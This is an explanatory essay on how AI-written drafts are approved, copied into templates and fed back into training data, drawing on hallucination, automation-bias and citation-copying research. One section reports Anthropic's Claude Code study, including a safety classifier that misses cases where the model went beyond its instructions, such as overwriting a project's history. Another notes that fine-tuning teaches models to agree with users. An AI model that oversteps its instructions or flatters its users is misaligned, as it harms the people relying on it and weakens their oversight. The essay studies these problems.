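# How AI-written drafts become institutional procedure and return to training data

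## From a model's draft to a standing procedure

Organisations settle routine matters once, and staff then follow that decision. A hospital has a discharge checklist, a court has a form of order, and a software team has a code base. Such a standing procedure (a template, policy, rule, code base or precedent) usually starts as somebody's draft. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a request, have written a growing share of first drafts.

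An AI draft may be text, code or a proposed decision. It has no official standing until a person, the approver, signs it, clicks to approve it or merges it into a project. Colleagues then copy the approved version. Some copies reach the public web, where AI developers gather text to train new models, and those models write further drafts. Researchers have measured many individual steps, but very few have followed one text through the whole cycle.

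### How a language model produces text

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, based on the request and the text so far. It picks one, adds it and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build this ability through pretraining, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When its predictions miss, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. The resulting base model holds broad knowledge up to a cutoff date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that it also holds the errors and outdated information in its training data.

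Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller scale and for a narrower purpose. Developers may show the model specialised material, such as a large set of radiological images, or reward the outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system looks up documents while it answers and adds their text to the request. A page published in the morning can therefore affect a draft that afternoon, whereas it would take months to affect the model through training, if a developer collected it at all.

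Because the model generates plausible continuations, it can produce plausible but false details, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for and got three confident but wrong expansions, one of which described it as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

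Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination does not depend on bad training data. Any model that generates text can also judge whether a statement is valid, because the probability it assigns to the statement can be used as a judgment. Generating valid text is harder, and a model's rate of false output is roughly at least twice its rate of misjudging validity. Errors in spelling and grammar are rare because both follow patterns that make validity easy to judge, but arbitrary facts follow no such patterns. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the data repeat it many times.

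Later training reduces the problem, but most benchmarks undermine that training by rewarding guesses. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy score was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

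According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Some recent models usually do. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. The highest accuracy on the benchmark is 68%, so even the most accurate model has many chances to guess.

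A retention period, which is how long an office must keep a certain kind of file, is more like a person's birthday than a country's capital, because it is an arbitrary number that few documents may state. It also varies from place to place.

### Seven stages and an invented example

In an invented case, the housing office of a small town asks a model to draft its records policy. A regulation requires the office to keep complaint files for seven years after a case closes, but the draft sets the period at five. The draft also describes the policy as a "robust framework", because the model often uses the word "robust", and it includes a useful clause that nobody requested, which halts all destruction of files while a lawsuit is pending.

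| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What usually drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A request, plus any documents supplied or retrieved | A text that looks finished | How uncertain each detail was |
| Approval | The AI draft and the approver's own knowledge | An official text | The approver's doubts, and often the model's part in the writing |
| Copying | The official text | Templates, other offices' policies, software settings | The reasons for the wording and the link to its source |
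| Publication | An adopted version | A public page or file | Earlier drafts, comments and correspondence |
| Collection | Public pages | A filtered training corpus | Corrections that came after the copy |
| Training | The corpus | New model weights | Which document supplied which detail |
| New draft | A new request | A new text that looks finished | Any sign that a detail began with an earlier model |

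The model may have given "five" a barely higher probability than "seven", but the draft shows only "five", which looks as certain as the text around it. Asking again can reveal the uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports three attempts to get one researcher's birthday from an open-source model that was told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong, and someone who asked once would have seen only one of them.

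In the invented office, the manager vaguely remembers the number as seven years. She emails a colleague, gets no reply and signs. Her signature approves the number she doubted along with the clauses she knows well, and the email stays in her mailbox. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the task needs, makes such a signature more likely. Asking the model to check its own work may not help much, because fine-tuning teaches models to agree with their users, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. Satisfaction with the result is also a poor guide. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI recognised that it weakened their voice and creativity, yet they were equally satisfied with the text. The models' edits also changed what the writing meant.

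Provenance, the record of where a text came from and who or what wrote it, often disappears when a draft becomes a standing procedure. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 scientific papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools in their methods or acknowledgements. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in their wider survey had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Their method cannot separate polishing from drafting, so AI may have only improved the grammar in some of those 40.

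European law permits part of this loss. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public administration. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty does not apply after human review or editorial control. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, not just the spelling, and someone must be legally responsible for the publication. The exemption is reasonable because a named person answers for the text, but later readers cannot tell which sentences the reviewer examined closely. AI providers must separately put machine-readable marks on output, except for source code.

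A neighbouring town likes the policy and uses it as a template, changing the name and logo. A contractor then sets the town's archive software to delete complaint files after five years, which it will do whether or not anyone reads the policy.

Even without AI, people can spread a number widely with little original data behind it. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two claims through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cited for these figures contained original data, and between 30% and 40% of the citation paths ended in a document that did not contain the figure. Meanwhile, the 70% figure had become an input to a computer model that calculates soil moisture. Both figures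 could be correct, but the available data are consistent with anything from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water.

In that record, hedged claims became unhedged in about 9% of citation paths, and the reverse happened in about 8%. The evidence that copying separates a claim from its source is therefore much stronger than the evidence that copying steadily removes hedges.

Both invented towns post their policies online. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the equivalent step in scholarship, where papers, reviews, decisions and corrections can enter searchable collections and training pipelines, and errors survive alongside useful content. A web crawl, which automatically copies public pages, picks up both policies. The developer then filters the material for harmful content and duplicates. A duplicate filter might discard one of the policies, leaving fewer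 copies of the error in the corpus, but it can't detect that five should be seven.

Repetition matters again once training begins. In the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, models go wrong on details that occur once and do well on those that recur. They assume a corpus without errors, so the next step is an inference and not their finding. If enough towns publish the five-year period, a new model that writes "five" is no longer guessing. It has learned accurately from a corpus that is wrong. (Repeated training on earlier models' output can also cost a model variety and accuracy across the board, an effect called model collapse.)

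A third town asks the newer model for a records policy and gets one that specifies five years. Retrieval can produce the same result without any new training, because the system may fetch the first town's page while it writes. Liu (2026) simulated this kind of shortcut in *When Generated Information Returns*. Four commercial models wrote short articles about twelve factual questions over five rounds. They drew on a continuing supply of outside material in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one. From the third round on, some writers also received the previous round's articles, while others received more outside material instead.

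By the last round, the complete false claim appeared 7.29 percentage points more often where articles had come back as input, but explicit endorsement of it was 8.33 points lower. The articles were more cautious but still repeated the error, for instance by attributing it to someone else. When Liu replaced the false detail in the returned articles with vaguer wording, the error came back about as often as before, presumably because the outside material still contained it. That material was heavily weighted towards falsehood, so we can infer little about the ordinary web from the size of these effects. But the result does show that articles can pass on an error even when they hedge it.

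### Errors, quirks and sound defaults

The five-year period is an error because it contradicts the regulation, a standard outside the text. "Robust framework" is a quirk, a habit of the model that is not necessarily wrong. The lawsuit clause is a sound default, a choice the office would have wanted but did not think to make.

Quirks can have a different origin from errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews research on the words that models overuse. The models' architecture and training data do not explain the habit. Models appear to have learned to favour these words from people's ratings during fine-tuning, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pattern fits this explanation, and a follow-up study of a Llama model supports it more directly. The review also cites an analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech, which found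 that speakers have since moved towards the models' vocabulary.

Copying entrenches all three, because whoever reuses a template takes all of it. Copying the lawsuit clause is clearly beneficial. A small office with no lawyer gets a protection it might never have written, its neighbours get it for free, and staff who move between them find the same rule. An organisation that refused to reuse drafts would lose these benefits and make new mistakes of its own. The labels can also change when a text is reused elsewhere. Seven years would be correct in the first town but an error in a town whose regulation requires ten.

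### Measuring entrenchment

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In its mathematical model, one AI system learns from N − 1 users and each user learns from the system. Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group almost surely fails to settle on the truth, however much evidence its members gather. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed one tenth. The group fails because users treat the system's view as independent evidence when it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge work against this effect, but they leave open which influence is stronger.

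Irreversibility is hard to observe in a records office, because staff can see that a mistake has lasted but not whether it is permanent. It is easier to measure how entrenched an item is, based on how many copies exist, how long they last and how difficult they are to correct. The irrigation study shows that researchers can count copies, at least where documents cite one another. On duration, *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists flawed claims, including learning styles and the Hawthorne effect, that have spread through academic writing for decades and in some cases for more than a century. The difficulty of correction includes staff time, legal steps and any harm that can no longer be undone.

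In the invented case, correcting the policy before the signature means changing one word. After the signature, the office also needs a new signature and a notice to staff. Once the neighbouring town has copied the policy, somebody has to know about the copy to correct it, and the template includes no list of users. Once the archive software has run, complaint files between five and seven years old are gone, and correcting the policy will not bring them back. After training, the developer can train the model further or filter the next corpus, but there is no line of text in the weights where "five" can be changed to "seven".

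Removal doesn't necessarily get harder at every stage or with every additional copy. A single edit is enough when forty offices take their retention periods from one central file, but two copies in forgotten archive settings could go on deleting records for years.

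## How people review and approve AI drafts

How closely the approver reads the draft determines whether anyone corrects the five-year period before the policy becomes official. Researchers have tested how closely programmers, physicians, radiologists and paid online participants read, and the results vary widely. Reviewers in one study let through more than four in five planted errors, while staff at some hospitals leave most AI drafts unused.

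### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors using advisory software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. A commission error occurs when someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An omission error occurs when someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The housing manager makes a commission error if she approves the five-year period with the regulation open on her desk. She makes an omission error if the regulation also requires a log of destroyed files and she overlooks this because the draft never mentions it.

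People can make either error without placing unusual trust in machines. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. An approver in that position might check the first few drafts closely, find that most are right, and then shorten her checks to make time for work that only she can do. A fault she misses often has no visible effect for months, so she doesn't learn that her checks have become too short.

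PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety staff, cites research in which people questioned a system less once it seemed reliable at least 70% of the time. It also cites Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), among others, for the finding that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to the bias. The housing manager only vaguely remembers seven years, so she has little basis for questioning a specific number in the draft.

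Careful checking looks like a poor use of time when faults are rare. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a serious fault and a proper check takes six minutes. The office then spends 20 hours checking for each fault present, or 40 hours for each fault caught if checks catch only half of them. If a fault would do the office less harm than losing those hours, the manager can defend skimming. Her calculation leaves out the harm to neighbouring towns, which will copy the policy with the same fault and had no say in how closely she read it.

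Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It reports invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Evaluators classed 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Major omissions were therefore about as common as major inventions, although the two rates have different denominators.

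### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

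The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If their misses were unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, not 6. The numbers are small, but people seem more likely to miss commands that the classifier also misses, so human approval after an automated check may add less protection than the two separate detection rates imply.

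Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the classifier, and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command couldn't damage their own projects. A developer with a live customer database might well check commands more carefully. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful than usual.

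Data from ordinary use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% given in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may just want the job done differently, rather than have spotted a danger. The rejections do show that people read and push back when asked about the direction of the work, whereas permission prompts can come up dozens or hundreds of times during it.

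Many users have stopped answering the prompts one by one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for the shell, which lets a program run other programs. An allow-rule approves all later commands of a certain kind in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can issue almost any command. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

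An allow-rule is already a small standing procedure. The user decides once, perhaps late in a long session, and the decision is saved in the settings file and applies to commands the model has not written yet. Anthropic's automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs, but they stay in the file and apply again when the user switches back.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do riskier work, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

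In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the model had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the model to clean up a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes the classifier as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

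### Physicians and faulty replies to patients

The testers might have done better with work they knew and cared about. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a task close to their daily routine. The physicians came from 13 clinics of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

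On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Still, 90% agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. If the percentages describe individual drafts, seven to nine physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited, and another four to eight changed something in it but left the error in place. An edit shows that someone worked on the text, but it is weak evidence that they checked the part that was wrong, which matters to anyone who later judges a document's reliability from its revision history.

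More than a fifth of the drafts had a fault, so rarity cannot explain the low detection rate. But twenty physicians are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody's health depended on the replies.

Wrong advice had a similar effect on radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less, but they still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

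### The effort of correcting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra work. For the experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited participants online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A line above each table gave a value, "according to the AI", for one year and one category of emissions, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on ones language models had made with the same kind of table.

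Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The extra work mainly made them less likely to mark suggestions as incorrect, so they missed more of the real errors but also raised fewer false alarms about suggestions that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

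For a policy that other offices will copy, a missed error does more harm than a needless query, because the error goes out with every copy, while the query only takes the manager an email. For an ordinary data set, the two kinds of mistake may be about equally harmful.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on its type than on the effort of correcting it. They caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with mixed-up digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of errors that required applying the tutorial's definitions, even though those definitions also appeared at the bottom of every screen. Errors did not slow participants down, as they spent an average of 54 seconds on incorrect suggestions and 55 on correct ones. The five-year retention period resembles the hardest type of error to catch. The sentence is clear and consistent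 with the rest of the policy, so even a close reader would have to open the regulation to find the mistake.

Neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start had a meaningful effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better. People who were sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. More than half of the participants had not answered the attitude survey, and they performed much like those with favourable views, which suggests that an ordinary pool of reviewers tends to accept AI suggestions.

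Accountability is often proposed as a remedy for automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that appear to affect the size of the bias. None of the experiments described here tests accountability well, because a small bonus puts much less at stake for a reviewer than having their name on a policy that destroys records. Even a named approver may in practice be accountable only for the fact that a review took place.

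### Where people reject or repair drafts

Some evidence shows people accepting too little advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Participants first made their own identification, then received advice and could switch. Both groups discarded correct advice significantly more often than they adopted incorrect advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as the public did, but they had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

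The order of events may explain part of the difference from the studies of drafts. These participants had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's advice, so switching meant abandoning their own answer. An approver usually starts with the AI's text and has no answer of her own to defend.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

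Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI replies to patients. Staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one live trial and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% at follow-up, and sent only 2.6% with minimal edits or none. In a fourth, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts in live trials almost always needed editing before clinicians sent them.

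Those clinicians clearly did not approve every draft, but the low rate of use measures how often a draft was worth having, not how many errors remained in the drafts they sent. The New York system also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total, so clinicians did not necessarily read and reject the drafts they left unused. The same clinic could have both the detection rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation and the rate of use in New York if its doctors ignored most drafts and read the rest too trustingly.

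Dictation provides more direct evidence that review can work. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech-recognition software. The figures probably come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of documents that professional transcriptionists reviewed. If so, correcting the text was the reviewers' main job, and they did not have to fit it between other duties.

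Some researchers conclude that automation bias is partly a result of how experiments are designed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Three studies in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four studies with a similar design found none. This is a reason for caution about the Anthropic and Beck experiments, whose participants lost nothing by being wrong. But the physicians and radiologists were experts doing familiar tasks, and they still often followed bad advice. Expertise probably helps most when experts form their own judgment before reading the machine's.

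### What separates careful review from routine approval

The studies differ in how often faults occurred and in what the reviewers could compare the output with.

| Study | Faulty items | What reviewers could compare the output with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | Their own sense of what is dangerous | 13.6% caught |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 replies | The patient's message and medical knowledge | About a third caught |
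| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | The mammogram | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the last 7 suggestions | A table and rules on the same screen | 31% to 82% caught, depending on the error |
| Dictated notes in O'Kane and colleagues | 63.6% before review | What the speaker had said | 7.8% after review |

People are generally better at detecting faults where faults are more common, but the tasks and the people differ so much that this pattern is weak evidence on its own. The decline in detection within Anthropic's sessions is a somewhat better comparison because the task stayed the same. But testers were also more tired by their fiftieth prompt than at the start, so the decline could reflect fatigue as much as the habit of approving harmless commands.

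Having something to compare with seems to matter at least as much. A transcriptionist can match a sentence with what the speaker said, and Beck's participants could find most errors by looking at the table below the suggestion. They did badly when they had to apply a rule as well. A policy draft normally arrives without the regulation beside it, which leaves the manager to judge whether a sentence sounds right, and sounding right is what language models are best at. (A judge who signs an order drafted by one side's lawyer can at least expect the other side to object.)

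Careful review also takes paid staff time. In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, which found that AI drafts may in some cases add editing work. If an organisation adopts AI drafts to save time and builds that saving into its staffing plan, staff won't have the time they need to check the drafts properly.

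The quality of review strongly affects how many faults enter circulation. Suppose 1,000 offices each receive an AI-written policy, and 20 of the policies contain a serious fault. Reviewers would sign about 17 of the faulty policies if they detected faults at the Anthropic testers' rate, about 13 at the rate of the physicians in the simulation, and two or three if review were as effective as it was for the dictated notes. The signatures would look the same in each case. Nobody has measured these rates for policies, so the calculation shows only how much depends on the kind of review.

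### What approvers carry into later work

Reviewing a machine's output can also change how people judge things on their own. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. A sample was positive if cells of one colour outnumbered cells of the other. Some participants received advice from a simulated AI that was right on 50 of 60 images but always misjudged those with a 40/60 split of dark and light cells.

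In the second of three experiments, with 199 participants, the assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 images wrong. Everyone then continued without the AI. The formerly assisted group still got 18% of these images wrong, against 5% for people who had never had it. They also tended to answer in the AI's direction on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had not seen while using the AI.

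A third experiment, with 197 participants, reversed the order for half of them. People who began with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 images wrong with its advice and then 33% wrong without it. Those who began alone got only 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI's advice appeared. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, but this was evidently not enough to stop people from picking up its errors.

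Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants in total for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. One experiment traced a bias from people to a neural network and back. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad. It amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When trained on accurate labels with a bias of three percentage points, the network reproduced that bias, but when the labels were random apart from the same bias, it classified every set as more sad.

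New participants then did the task, and their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to 61% by the last block of trials. They gave each answer before seeing the network's, so the rise can't be simple copying. A separate group who saw other people's answers showed no such rise. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when they disagreed with the AI and 11% of the time when they disagreed with a person. Telling participants that the network was a human weakened the rise without removing it, so both the consistency of the AI's answers and its reputation contributed.

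The same process can improve people's judgment. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their independent estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a comparable amount, measured against its own pattern, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. If an office's model gets retention periods right, its staff may therefore come to know them better.

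Both sets of experiments used quick judgments with one right answer, repeated dozens or hundreds of times. A manager who approves two policies a month gets far less exposure, though she spends longer reading each one. Vicente and Matute's participants were students and online recruits without medical expertise, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. Evidence from real workplaces is thin. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up that found warnings reduce the effect, cites one case study in which clinicians' decisions changed, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

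If the effect lasts in ordinary office work, correcting the policy would not fully remove the five-year period. A manager who had approved that number often enough could write it into the next policy herself, and nothing in the new document would show that it came from a model.

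## How approved wording is copied into templates

Copying the policy spreads the five-year period much faster than the manager's own memory could, and to people who have never used the model.

### Why organisations copy

Copying approved wording saves staff from having to decide again what to write. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms store much of what they know in routines, their regular ways of doing things, and that staff preserve this knowledge by using it. A new branch can copy a working routine without anyone understanding why each part is there. Nelson and Winter also compared a routine to a truce, because staff have stopped arguing about who does what and changing one part could restart the argument.

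The clerk in the neighbouring town has a similar reason to leave the policy alone. Nobody will ask her why she kept the five-year period, but to change it to seven she would have to find the regulation, persuade her manager and explain how the first town came to approve a wrong number. She may reasonably assume that somebody there checked the number. She would also share the blame with the first town if the period later proved wrong, but would answer alone for a change that went badly.

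*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, helps explain why her town used a neighbour's policy. They asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike. Laws and funders force some of the similarity, shared professional training produces more, and the rest comes from imitation. Organisations are most likely to imitate when they are unsure what to do and can see another that looks successful or legitimate. Imitation can make an organisation look respectable even if it doesn't improve the work, so the spread of a policy is poor evidence that the policy is right.

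People don't always do what the document says. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the general idea of a routine from what particular people do on particular days. What people do varies, and those variations can change the routine. An experienced clerk in the first town might keep complaint files for seven years out of habit, whatever the policy says. Her habit protects the files in her own office, but the neighbouring town copies only the document, and its archive software applies the policy as written.

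### The Van der Geer reference

Sample text can spread in the same way without any AI. To show authors how to format a reference, Elsevier made up a paper from 2000 called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Kroonenberg, a retired statistician from Leiden University, came across the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. One of the names was almost the same as a former colleague's, so he looked for the paper, but he found neither it nor the journal. An Italian journal had a similar name, but it had started only in 2002, and the reference gave a volume number of 163.

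Harzing searched the Web of Science, a citation database, on 24 October 2017 and found 398 publications that cited the invented paper. Nearly 90% of them were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings.

She found the likely explanation on the website of a renewable energy conference. Its template laid out an entire paper, from the title to the reference list, and included the Van der Geer paper as a sample reference. Authors were meant to replace the sample text with their own, but some apparently forgot. A few papers also still cited the template's sample book and book chapter, which supports this explanation. Other conferences had probably borrowed the Procedia template, including the reference.

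Forgotten sample text doesn't explain every case. Harzing obtained 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that listed the reference, and eight of them cited it for claims on completely unrelated subjects, such as semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs. She suspects that numbered references are partly responsible, because a number in the text doesn't show an author or editor what it refers to. She also thinks typesetting software may have added errors. When reporters contacted citing authors for Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), several blamed some kind of mistake. One publisher agreed to a correction.

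Newspapers in several countries covered the story, but the citations continued. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, counted more than 500. The yearly number had fallen, largely because Elsevier had stopped publishing the two Procedia series that produced most of the citations. The number from journal articles had stayed fairly stable. A blog at Rutgers University (2020) reported 1,180 citations in Google Scholar, which covers more publications. Elsevier's support page *How should I prepare the references in my manuscript?*, last updated in September 2025, still uses the reference as an example, now dated 2010 and with a DOI, an identifier that normally leads to a real publication. The page also has a second version of the reference, dated 2018, which places the same invented paper in *Heliyon*, a real journal.

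A correction to one paper does nothing to the template that produced the mistake. Elsevier could replace its example with a real paper in a few minutes, but that wouldn't change the templates that conference organisers have already downloaded. (Language models can also invent references of their own, with no template to trace them to.)

### Copying in hospital records

Hospital software makes it possible to measure copying on a much larger scale. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes that staff at a Pennsylvania health system wrote between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. Nearly half of that came from notes by a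 different author, although some of it may reflect templates both authors used. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying a rational response to badly designed software. The system requires a new note for each visit or each day in hospital, and few clinicians have time to search the old ones, so the easiest way to keep an important fact visible is to copy it forward. A ban on copying would scatter the facts across more notes. But errors are copied too, and a record can end up with so many copies of one that nobody can correct them all, especially as the software offers no way to mark a statement as wrong.

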